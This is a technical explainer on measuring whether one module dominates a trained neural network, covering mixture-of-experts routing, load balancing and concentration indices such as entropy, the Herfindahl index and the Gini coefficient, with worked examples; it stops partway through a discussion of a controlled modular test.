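# How to Measure Whether One Module Dominates a Trained Neural Network

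## Modules, routers and the question of dominance

Large neural networks consist of parts that do separate work and then combine their results. A module is any such part whose effect a researcher can measure by itself, such as an attention head or a layer of a language model. The question of dominance is whether a few modules control most of what a trained network does or many share control.

Some engineers ask whether one module dominates because they want smaller models. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes the usual procedure for models built from many parallel subnetworks called experts: rank the experts by some statistic, delete the lowest-ranked, and recover the lost ability with further training. Others want to understand how a model computes its answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021)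 reports that a few specific attention heads let very small language models pick up patterns from their context. A third reason is to find out whether a behaviour depends on one part, because damage to that part would then destroy the behaviour. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B began to produce repetitive, uninformative text after three of its 6,144 experts were removed.

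### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. To do this, it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

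Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. If h is the vector at one position, and one leaves out a step that rescales the inputs, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The residual stream is the running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage and colleagues describe it. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one module's output without removing the others. But later layers take the altered sum as input, so their outputs change too.

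Some recent designs only partly fit this description. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a residual stream widened to four parallel vectors, which a small matrix mixes between layers. Each layer still adds its output to the stream, but the mixing redistributes earlier layers' outputs among the four vectors.

### Loss and KL divergence

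Testing whether a module matters requires a measure of the network's performance. For language models, this is usually the next-token loss, which is −ln p at each position, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and 0.1 gives 2.30 nats. Researchers average the loss over many positions. A rise of 0.1 nats in this average means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has fallen by about a tenth.

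Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. When Su and colleagues removed their three experts, perplexity on a standard Wikipedia text set rose from 8.70 to 59.86, which means the average loss rose by about 1.9 nats. When they removed randomly chosen experts, perplexity was 8.71.

The loss registers only the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole output distributions. With P for the original model's probabilities and Q for those of the altered model, it is

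D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)], summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and an intervention changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, so a study has to fix the order. It can be computed without a correct answer, which makes it useful on text the model writes itself.

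### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Its output is

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the selected experts i,

where x is the vector entering the layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the gate weight, the number that multiplies that output before the layer adds everything up.

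The router selects the experts and sets their gate weights. It is a small learned function, usually a single matrix, that gives every expert a score for each token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with k = 2 only the first two experts run.

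Models differ in how they turn the router's probabilities into gate weights. OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), a fully open model built to make such research possible, uses the softmax probabilities unchanged, which here are 0.64 and 0.24. Other models rescale the selected weights to sum to one, which would give 0.73 and 0.27. Comparing raw gate weights across models can therefore be misleading.

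The design is attractive because it saves computation. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes it as separating total from active parameters, since the model stores all its experts but runs only some of them for each token. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token.

Published models vary widely in how many experts they have and how few they run. The sizes below come from Muennighoff and colleagues, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4*, and three papers that work with other groups' models. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes for GPT-OSS and Gemma, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) for Qwen3.5, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) for Kimi K3.

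| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |

The last column counts shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router's scores. Their outputs join the sum without a gate weight:

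y = Σ E_j(x) over the shared experts + Σ g_i(x) E_i(x) over the selected experts.

*VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) describes shared experts as meant to absorb common knowledge, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Whether this helps is disputed. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs one shared expert. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, and they point out that it cuts the number of possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. Qwen3 has no shared experts, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one.

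Shared experts also complicate any measure of dominance, because they run on every token and so top a usage ranking by design. Researchers therefore have to state whether their ranking includes them. Engmann and colleagues left shared experts untouched and compared only the routed ones.

### Load balancing

Without a countermeasure, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that the router selects often early on receives more training, improves, and is then selected for still more tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with no countermeasure and found that every token in its first mixture-of-experts layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some tokens, and the rest stayed almost unused. This concentration also slows computation, because large models keep their experts on different chips, and the other chips have to wait for an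 overloaded one.

Load balancing is training pressure that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave the usual version, an extra term in the training loss:

L = α · N · Σ f_i P_i, summed over all N experts.

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the router's mean probability for expert i over the same batch. Under even routing with one expert per token, f_i and P_i are both 1/N, so the sum is 1/N, and multiplying by N makes it 1 for any number of experts. If the router instead sends every token to one expert out of four, with probability 0.9, the expression gives 4 × 1 × 0.9 = 3.6. Because f_i is a count, training cannot adjust it directly and can only lower the probabilities P_i, most strongly for the experts with the most tokens. The coefficient α sets the strength of this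 term. Fedus and colleagues chose 0.01, and OLMoE uses the same value.

The effect of the load-balancing term depends on how much text it is computed over. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Demons in the Detail* that training software usually computes the term on one small slice of the batch at a time, which may hold only a handful of texts from a single domain. The router then has to spread even a page of computer code evenly over all the experts. In their experiments, no expert's selection frequency passed 0.15 on code or mathematics with this method. When they counted tokens over the whole batch, many experts passed 0.2 on mathematics, and the models also predicted text better. Qwen3 uses the whole-batch version, so its training allows an expert to receive an ordinary share of all tokens but a large share of the mathematical ones.

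*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a newer method that drops the extra term to avoid gradients that compete with the main task. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), the layer adds a bias to each expert's score before selection. After each batch, the bias rises by a fixed step if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls by the same step if it received more. DeepSeek-V4 relies mainly on this method, with a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

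In Kimi K3, a bias of this kind affects which experts run but not their gate weights, which come from the uncorrected scores. The router can therefore select an expert because of the bias and still give it a small weight. This is one reason to measure separately how often the router selects an expert and how much gate weight the expert receives.

In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts by the token's identity, with no learned choice. How often those experts run therefore reflects how common their tokens are in the text. Teng and colleagues stress that equal traffic does not make experts equally competent, so balancing also provides limited evidence about dominance.

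### Modules that no router selects

Attention heads, layers and neurons can serve as modules too. An attention layer has several parallel heads. Software usually concatenates their results and multiplies by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the outputs. Each head therefore adds a separate term to the residual stream, much as an expert does. Similarly, each neuron in a feed-forward network contributes its activation times a fixed vector of output weights.

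No router chooses among attention heads. Every head runs on every token, so selection counts cannot distinguish the heads, and any measure of how much the network uses a head must use another quantity, such as the size of its output.

The answer also depends on what counts as a module. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, 1,536 attention heads, 6,144 experts and about 4.7 million expert neurons (768 per expert). One layer might account for much of a behaviour even though none of its 128 experts stands out. A claim that one module dominates therefore means little without a stated set of modules for comparison.

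### Scoring the modules, then summarising the scores

Every measurement of dominance has two steps. The researcher first gives each module a score, and then summarises how unequal the scores are.

The scores come in three kinds:

- Usage is how often the network selects a module, or how much gate weight the module receives, over a set of inputs.
- Influence is how much a stated outcome changes when a researcher intervenes on the module in a stated way, for example by removing its output.
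- An attribution share is the part of an output that a rule credits to the module when it divides the whole among all modules.

Usage can be measured just by watching the network run, but measuring influence requires changing the network, and a module can rank high on one and low on the other. A single intervention can also yield more than one score. Engmann and colleagues remove an expert at one token and record both the change in loss and how far the layer's output moves, because a shift in the residual stream may not change the model's prediction.

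Researchers summarize the modules' scores with a concentration index, a single number such as entropy or the Gini coefficient. Scores of 70, 10, 10 and 10 are more concentrated than four equal scores of 25. Because the index depends only on the proportions, it is the same whether removing the top module increases the loss by 2 nats or 0.002. Influence can therefore be highly concentrated in a network where no single module matters much.

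## Turning a set of scores into one measure of concentration

Most concentration indices begin by turning the modules' scores into shares of their total:

p_i = s_i / Σ s_j,

where s_i is the score of module i and the sum runs over all n modules. The arithmetic is the same whether the scores measure usage or influence, but the results can differ greatly.

### An example with four modules

Suppose a layer has four modules, A to D, and runs exactly one of them on each input. A researcher removes that module's output and records how much the loss rises.

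| Module | Usage | Effect per use (nats) | Total influence (nats) | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 5.3% |
| B | 30% | 0.02 | 0.0060 | 7.9% |
| C | 29% | 0.02 | 0.0058 | 7.7% |
| D | 1% | 6 | 0.0600 | 79.2% |

Effect per use is the average rise in loss from removing a module, taken over the inputs on which it runs. Total influence is the same average taken over all inputs, including those on which the module is inactive and removing it does not change the loss. Total influence therefore equals usage, the share of inputs on which the module runs, multiplied by effect per use.

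Module A is used most but has the lowest total influence. Module D runs on only one input in a hundred, but removing it cuts the probability of the correct token on those inputs by a factor of about 400, so D accounts for 79% of the total influence. Because only one module runs at a time, the four modules' influences add up to the damage from removing all four, 0.0758 nats. They need not add up this way in a layer that runs several modules together.

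### Entropy and effective numbers

The Shannon entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one module has everything and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all shares are equal. In the example it is 1.13 nats for usage and 0.74 for total influence, out of a possible 1.39. Many papers use logarithms to base 2 and report bits, which makes the maximum for four modules 2.

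Raw entropy is hard to interpret. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) compare it to the radius of a sphere, which grows with the volume but does not measure it. In *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, their review of such indices for psychiatric research, they favour measures that obey the replication principle, under which pooling two separate, equally diverse groups should double the measure. Suppose half the inputs move to a second set of four modules with the same pattern of usage. Entropy rises only from 1.13 to 1.83, but its exponential doubles from 3.10 to 6.21.

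The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is an effective number, meaning the number of equally sized modules that would have the same entropy. In the example, it is 3.10 for usage and 2.09 for total influence.

Converting entropy to an effective number of experts can change how even the usage seems. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) reports usage entropies of about 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and therefore a maximum entropy of 7 bits. The paper describes this as 71–79% of the maximum, which sounds fairly even, but the effective number (2 to the power of the entropy in bits) is 32 to 45 experts out of 128.

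A second effective number comes from the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

HHI = Σ p_i².

For usage in the example, the HHI is the probability that two randomly chosen inputs run the same module. The HHI is 0.334 for usage and 0.641 for total influence. Its inverse, 1/HHI, again gives an equivalent number of equal modules, which is 2.99 for usage and 1.56 for total influence.

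Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 0, the formula gives the number of modules with a share above zero. As q approaches 1 it gives exp(H), and at q = 2 it gives 1/HHI. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which adapts these measures for machine learning, also includes the limit as q goes to infinity, which is 1 divided by the largest share. In the example, these four values of q give 4, 3.10, 2.99 and 2.50 for usage, and 4, 2.09, 1.56 and 1.26 for total influence.

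Higher orders make the result depend more on the largest shares. If D stopped running and A took over its 1% of inputs, the entropy-based number for usage would fall by 0.14 and the Herfindahl-based number by 0.07. Entropy therefore suits a researcher who cares about rarely used modules, and the Herfindahl index suits one who cares mainly about the top few.

The Herfindahl index is also related to load balancing. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, consider the balancing term that Fedus and colleagues introduced, in the ideal case where each expert's fraction of the tokens equals its mean router probability. Without its coefficient α, the term then equals the number of experts, n, divided by the Herfindahl-based effective number. Training with this term pushes the effective number towards n, so a high effective number for usage in the trained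 model is partly a result of the penalty.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, compares every module with every other. With m for the mean score, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2 n² m).

In the example, the six gaps in usage between pairs of modules add up to 1.18. The double sum counts each gap twice, giving 2.36, and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8. The Gini is 2.36 / 8 = 0.295 for usage and 0.555 for total influence.

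Software usually computes an equivalent form that needs only one sort. With the scores in ascending order, s_(1) to s_(n),

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) s_(i) / (n Σ s_(i)).

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) derives this form from the pairwise one by counting how often each score is added and subtracted. The score in position i is larger than i − 1 others and smaller than n − i others, so the sum of gaps adds it i − 1 times and subtracts it n − i times, giving it a weight of 2i − n − 1. For four modules, the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. With usages of 0.01, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.40, the weighted sum is 1.18, and dividing by 4 gives 0.295 again.

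Each module's weight in the Gini depends on its rank, not on the size of its score. Moving one percentage point of usage from A to D lowers the Gini by 0.015, while moving it from A to B lowers it by only 0.005, because A and B are next to each other in the ranking.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen indices against six properties they consider desirable, and only the Gini coefficient had all six. Three of these properties are that the index stays the same when you multiply every score by the same number, stays the same when you duplicate the whole list, and rises when you add a module with a score of zero. The entropy measures in the comparison use squared values, so this result is not a reason to reject the entropy of usage shares.

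Whether a property on the list is desirable also depends on the purpose. If the example layer gains four more modules that never run, the Gini for usage rises from 0.295 to 0.648, while the effective number stays at 3.10. The Gini is more useful for finding out how much of the layer goes to waste, and the effective number is more useful for finding out how many modules share the work.

Very different distributions can also have the same Gini. For example, one layer of 128 experts might have 8 that receive half of all selections and 120 that split the rest evenly, while another has 72 that share all selections equally and 56 that receive none. Both layers have a Gini of about 0.44. Bar Joseph and colleagues point out that entropy and the Gini may diverge when a few experts are overloaded and the rest share the remainder evenly, as in the first layer.

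| | 8 experts receive half | 56 experts receive none |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 62 | 72 |
| Effective number (Herfindahl) | 30 | 72 |
| Largest share | 6.3% | 1.4% |

Only the layer in the first column has anything like a dominant group, and the Gini does not distinguish it from the other.

Adding the same amount to every score lowers the Gini, which matters when the scores have a large shared baseline. *Output Dilution* (2026) applies the coefficient to the accuracies of 64 experts to look for experts that specialise in moral content. It reports values of 0.016 to 0.023 and concludes that the experts do not specialise, using its own scale, which puts mild specialisation at 0.05 to 0.15. But guessing alone produces some accuracy. If guessing gave 50% and the experts averaged 75%, subtracting the 50% would triple the Gini, raising 0.023 to 0.069,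 which is within the paper's range for mild specialisation. The paper's conclusion may well be right, but the low values are weak support for it.

### The largest share, MaxVio and the coefficient of variation

The simplest index is the largest share, which is 40% for usage in the example and 79% for total influence. It depends only on the top module's share, so usages of 40, 30, 29 and 1% give the same value as 40, 20, 20 and 20%.

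*EntropyMoE* (2026) reports the two most used experts' combined share of assignments, which would be 70% here, and the number of active experts, defined as those with at least 1% of assignments. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts the experts that receive more than 1%. Module D receives exactly 1%, so the first count would include it and the second would not, although it accounts for most of the total influence.

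MaxVio, short for maximal violation, comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. It measures how far the busiest expert exceeds an even load:

MaxVio = (largest load − mean load) / mean load.

MaxVio is zero when all loads are equal. For the usage figures, it is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.60, so the busiest module handles 60% more inputs than its even share. MaxVio equals n times the largest share, minus 1, so it contains the same information as that share.

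The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-MoE*, use it to track how evenly experts work over the most recent rounds of training. Large scores affect it most, because the standard deviation squares each module's distance from the mean. It is in fact another form of the Herfindahl index, as

CV² = n × HHI − 1.

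All the indices agree that total influence in the example is more concentrated than usage, and that effect per use is more concentrated still:

| Index | Equal scores | One module has everything | Usage | Total influence | Effect per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number (entropy) | 4 | 1 | 3.10 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Effective number (Herfindahl) | 4 | 1 | 2.99 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.75 | 0.295 | 0.555 | 0.743 |
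| Largest share | 25% | 100% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| MaxVio | 0 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.17 | 2.97 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.71 |

The choice of score affects measured concentration far more than the choice of index does, so a paper that reports a Gini coefficient "of the experts" without naming the score omits the more important choice.

### Comparing models of different sizes

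With n modules, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, although its range is often given as 0 to 1. The maximum for four modules is 0.75, so the 0.555 for total influence is 74% of the maximum and the 0.295 for usage is 39%.

Mixture-of-experts layers that select several experts per token add a further complication. Suppose a layer has E experts and always uses the same k of them equally. Two experts then differ only if one of them is in use and the other is not. There are k(E − k) such pairs, each with a gap of 1/k between the shares, and the pairwise formula reduces to

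G = 1 − k/E.

If a layer sent every token to the same fixed group of experts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.875 for OLMoE's 8 of 64 experts, 0.938 for Qwen3's 8 of 128 and 0.982 for Kimi K3's 16 of 896. These values differ because the layers differ in size, and they don't depend on what the experts compute or how well the model performs. The effective number of experts would be 8, 8 and 16.

For selection counts, 1 − k/E is also the highest possible Gini, because a token can select each expert only once and so no expert can receive more than 1/k of all selections. Gate weight has no such limit, because one selected expert can receive nearly all of it. Some designs have no fixed k. In *Lightweight Mixture of Experts for Efficient Multimodal Multi-task Learning*, Kowsher, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) keep every expert whose weight reaches a set fraction of the highest, so the number of active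 experts varies from token to token.

A common correction is to rescale an index so that it runs from 0 to 1 for any number of modules. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) does this in two ways. It divides entropy by its maximum, ln n, and it rescales the effective number as

U = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1).

For usage in the example, the rescaled entropy is 0.82 and the rescaled effective number, U, is 0.70. For total influence, they are 0.53 and 0.36. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing one paper's rescaled entropy with another's rescaled effective number would show a difference even if the underlying scores were identical.

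Rescaling only sets the ends of the range. If a designer splits every expert into two halves that always run together, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the effective number of experts doubles while the Gini coefficient stays the same.

### Averages and small samples

An index can describe each input separately or all inputs together. In the example, every input runs one module, so the effective number is 1 for any single input and 3.10 for all inputs together. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* reports both, as local and global usage. Local usage shows how many experts combine on a typical input, while global usage shows whether different inputs use different experts. Global usage can therefore be high even if each input relies on a single expert.

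The result also depends on whether one averages across inputs before or after taking the exponential of the entropy. Suppose one input uses a single expert and another uses four equally. Their effective numbers are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Averaging the entropies first and then taking the exponential gives 2. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* notes that averaging the effective numbers never gives a smaller result than averaging the entropies first, and that the gap grows as inputs differ more.

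Averaging over batches distorts results in a similar way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* that averaging a non-linear index over small batches gives a different value from computing it on the whole distribution. The average makes usage look more concentrated than it is, because a small batch rarely contains the full variety of inputs. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* therefore distinguishes MaxVio computed on a whole validation set from MaxVio computed on each training batch.

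Entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average. With n modules and N independent inputs, the shortfall is roughly (n − 1)/2N nats, which is small for a single layer and a few thousand inputs but serious when the number of categories is huge. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) recorded which expert ranked first in each of 24 layers, with 16 experts per layer, and treated the whole sequence as one path. There are 2^96 possible paths, but the sample had only 7.18 million tokens, so the estimate could not have exceeded 22.8 bits even if every token had taken a different path. The paper reports 22.20 bits for a model whose layers route independently, so the true entropy may be far higher. It reports 21.14 bits for its own design, which links the choices of neighbouring layers, and the real difference between the two models may be larger than the reported one.

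Small samples can distort measurements of influence even more. If a researcher tests the four-module layer on 100 random inputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them runs D. The measured total influence then consists of the small contributions from A, B and C. Its effective number is 2.95, and its largest share is B's, at 38%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that no module dominates, because the sample missed D.

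### Scale, identity and sign

The indices ignore scale. If removing each module in the example raised the loss by a thousandth as much, module D would still hold 79% of the total influence, even though removing it would raise the average loss by only 0.00006 nats. For this reason, Balogh, who uses the Gini to measure how evenly a model's internal code responds to different changes in its input, also reports the average size of the weakest responses. A claim that one module dominates likewise needs to include the top module's influence in nats as well as its share.

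The indices also don't depend on which module has which score. In the example, usage and total influence could have had the same Gini even though A ranks first on one and D on the other. The leading module can also differ between kinds of text. Suppose a layer sends 70% of the tokens in computer code to A, 70% of those in French to B, and 10% to each of the other modules in both cases. The Gini is 0.45 for either kind of text, but 0.30 for an equal mixture, because A and B then each receive 40% of the tokens.

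*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), which computes a Gini over routing weight averaged across tasks, adds a second measure to deal with this. For each pair of domains, it computes the Jaccard similarity between their sets of top experts, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A value near 1 means the same experts lead in both domains. The ratio can also compare two kinds of score. In the example, the top two modules are A and B by usage but D and B by total influence, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/3.

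The standard indices also don't account for similarity between modules. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* aims to remove this limitation. If B and C computed the same function, it would be reasonable to count them as one module, which would lower the effective number for usage from 3.10 to 2.06.

Finally, all these formulas assume that no score is negative. But a score can be negative because removing the module lowers the loss, or by chance when the effect is small. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, so the largest "share" is 1,000%. The Gini formula gives 14.25, and the entropy formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. Hurley and Rickard use only the size of each value, which avoids the problem but treats a module that harms performance like one that helps it. Setting negative scores to zero hides the harmful modules. Computing one index for the positive scores and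 another for the negative ones accounts for both kinds of module.

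## Measuring how often each module is used

Module usage is simple to record, but the results are easy to misread. Two researchers can report different usage for the same router on the same text because there are several things they could count.

### What a usage figure counts

Take again the router that gives four experts probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, in a layer that runs the top two. Even for this single token, there are at least three ways to divide usage among the experts:

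| Quantity | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Effective number (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selections | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Gate weight after selection | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 1.79 |
| Router probability before selection | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 2.58 |

Selection counts give equal usage to the first two experts, although the layer multiplies the first one's output by a much larger number. Router probabilities taken before the selection give 12% of the usage to two experts that never ran, so they describe the router's scoring better than the layer's computation.

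Bar Joseph and colleagues use two of these quantities, the mean router probability and the selection rate, which is the fraction of tokens for which an expert is among the top k. The selection rates in a layer add up to k, so dividing them by k gives each expert's share of selections. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so if the load were even, each expert would run on 6.25% of tokens and receive 0.78% of selections.

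Measured usage also depends on which tokens are counted. The input to a language model contains padding, markers for the start and end of the text, and chat formatting, which the router also sends to experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues exclude these tokens and average over the rest. Other studies record only the last token of each text, where the model predicts what comes next.

Usage also depends on the text, so a usage index describes a network running on a particular body of text. Bar Joseph and colleagues ran the same passages through Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hebrew and in English. In the last layers, the router sent the Hebrew tokens to a small group of experts and spread the English tokens more evenly. After further training on text that was about 60% Hebrew, the router spread Hebrew more evenly than English in most layers.

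Averaging across layers can cause a further error. Bar Joseph and colleagues computed a language preference for each expert by taking its mean router probability on Hebrew minus its mean on English, then dividing by the sum of the two. For each expert number, they averaged this preference over all 48 layers, and they counted 28 experts that prefer Hebrew, 44 that prefer English and 56 that the languages share. But expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next are different networks that share only a number. Averaging their unrelated preferences pulls the result towards zero, so the count probably understates how many experts prefer one language.

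Counting shared experts can also change the measured shares of use. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 routed experts per token and always runs two shared ones. If a researcher includes the shared experts, each accounts for 12.5% of all expert runs, while the average routed expert accounts for 1.2%.

### Average usage and usage on each input

Let M be the module that runs and X the input. H(M) is the entropy of the average usage over all inputs, and H(M|X) is the average of the entropies for the separate inputs. The difference between them is the mutual information:

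I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M|X).

Mutual information measures how much the input tells us about which module runs. It is zero if the router treats all inputs alike. Suppose a layer has four modules and receives four equally common kinds of input. Three extreme cases are:

| Case | H(M) | H(M\|X) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse: one module handles everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced specialisation: each kind of input has its own module | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
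| Balanced indifference: every kind of input uses all four modules equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

A researcher needs both the entropy of average usage and the average entropy per input to tell collapse, specialisation and indifference apart. The entropy of average usage distinguishes collapse from the other two, but not specialisation from indifference. The average entropy per input is the same for collapse and specialisation.

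The result depends heavily on what X stands for. If X is the individual token, a top-k router selects k experts for every token, so the entropy of its selections on each token is always ln k. The mutual information is then H(M) − ln k and contains no information beyond the average usage. For example, Bar Joseph and colleagues' usage entropy of 5.0 to 5.5 bits for Qwen3-30B-A3B implies 2.0 to 2.5 bits of mutual information between token and expert, out of a possible 4. A layer that used all experts equally but assigned tokens to them by an arbitrary fixed rule would reach the full 4 bits without its experts specialising in anything meaningful.

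To measure whether experts specialise in subjects or languages, X has to be the subject or the language. The layer in the previous section sends 70% of code to A, 70% of French to B, and 10% of each kind of text to each of the other three modules. If half the tokens are code and half are French, H(M) is 1.19 nats and H(M|X) is 0.94 nats, so the mutual information is 0.25 nats. The maximum for two equally common kinds of text is 0.69 nats.

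Small samples make estimates of mutual information too high, because they lower the entropy estimate more for each kind of text than for the whole sample. With d kinds of text, n modules and N independent inputs, the excess is roughly (d − 1)(n − 1)/(2N) nats. For four kinds of text, 64 experts and 1,000 inputs, the excess is about 0.09 nats even if the router ignores the kind of text.

### A controlled test with known rules

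In natural text, nobody knows which inputs should go to the same module. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem by generating their own data. Each example consists of some numbers and a label identifying the rule to apply to them. In their simplest task, each rule is a different weighted sum of two numbers, so the correct answer for the same two numbers depends on the rule.

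They trained about 20,000 small models on tasks with 2 to 32 equally common rules, and gave each modular system as many modules as there were rules. They compared four designs:

- The monolithic system is one large network with no modules.
- In the modular system, each module produces an answer and a confidence score. The system turns the scores into activation probabilities and uses them to weight the answers.
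- The third system is the same except that the activation probabilities depend only on the rule label, so the numbers cannot distract it.
- The oracle system does not learn its routing. The researchers assign each rule to its own module.

To measure uneven usage, Mittal and colleagues introduced two indices. With R modules and p(m) for the average activation probability of module m, they are

Collapse-Avg = R/(R − 1) · Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

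Collapse-Worst = 1 − R · min p(m).

Collapse-Avg adds up how far the underused modules fall below an even share, and the factor in front makes its maximum 1. Collapse-Worst depends only on the least used module, so it reaches 1 if any module is unused. Both are zero when usage is even. In the four-module layer with usages of 40, 30, 29 and 1%, only module D is below the even share of 25%, by 24 percentage points, so Collapse-Avg is 4/3 × 0.24 = 0.32. Collapse-Worst is 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96.

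Three further metrics measure specialisation, and lower values are better for all three. Alignment is the distance between a table of how often each module is active on each rule and the nearest table in which every rule has its own module. Inverse mutual information is 1 − I(M; rule)/ln R, so it is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 for none. Adaptation tests whether module usage changes to match when the rules become more or less common.

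For comparison, Mittal and colleagues also activated modules at random. This produced no collapse, because every module was active equally often, but it scored poorly on all three specialisation metrics. The oracle system also had no collapse, and it specialised perfectly. Even usage therefore doesn't show whether a router has learned the structure of the task or ignores its input.

The trained modular systems specialised more than random activation but far less than the oracle, and some of their modules were underused. Both problems grew with the number of rules. Specialisation also improved performance, mainly in tasks with many rules. The oracle did best in 61% of the experiments and the ordinary modular system in 7%.

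Using the modules evenly is at least a reasonable goal in this set-up, because the rules are equally common and each could have its own module. Candocia and colleagues tested a model with more experts than necessary, fitting 16 linear experts to data from six clusters, each with its own linear rule. They counted a run as successful if the KL divergence between the true distribution and the fitted one was at most 0.02 nats on new data.

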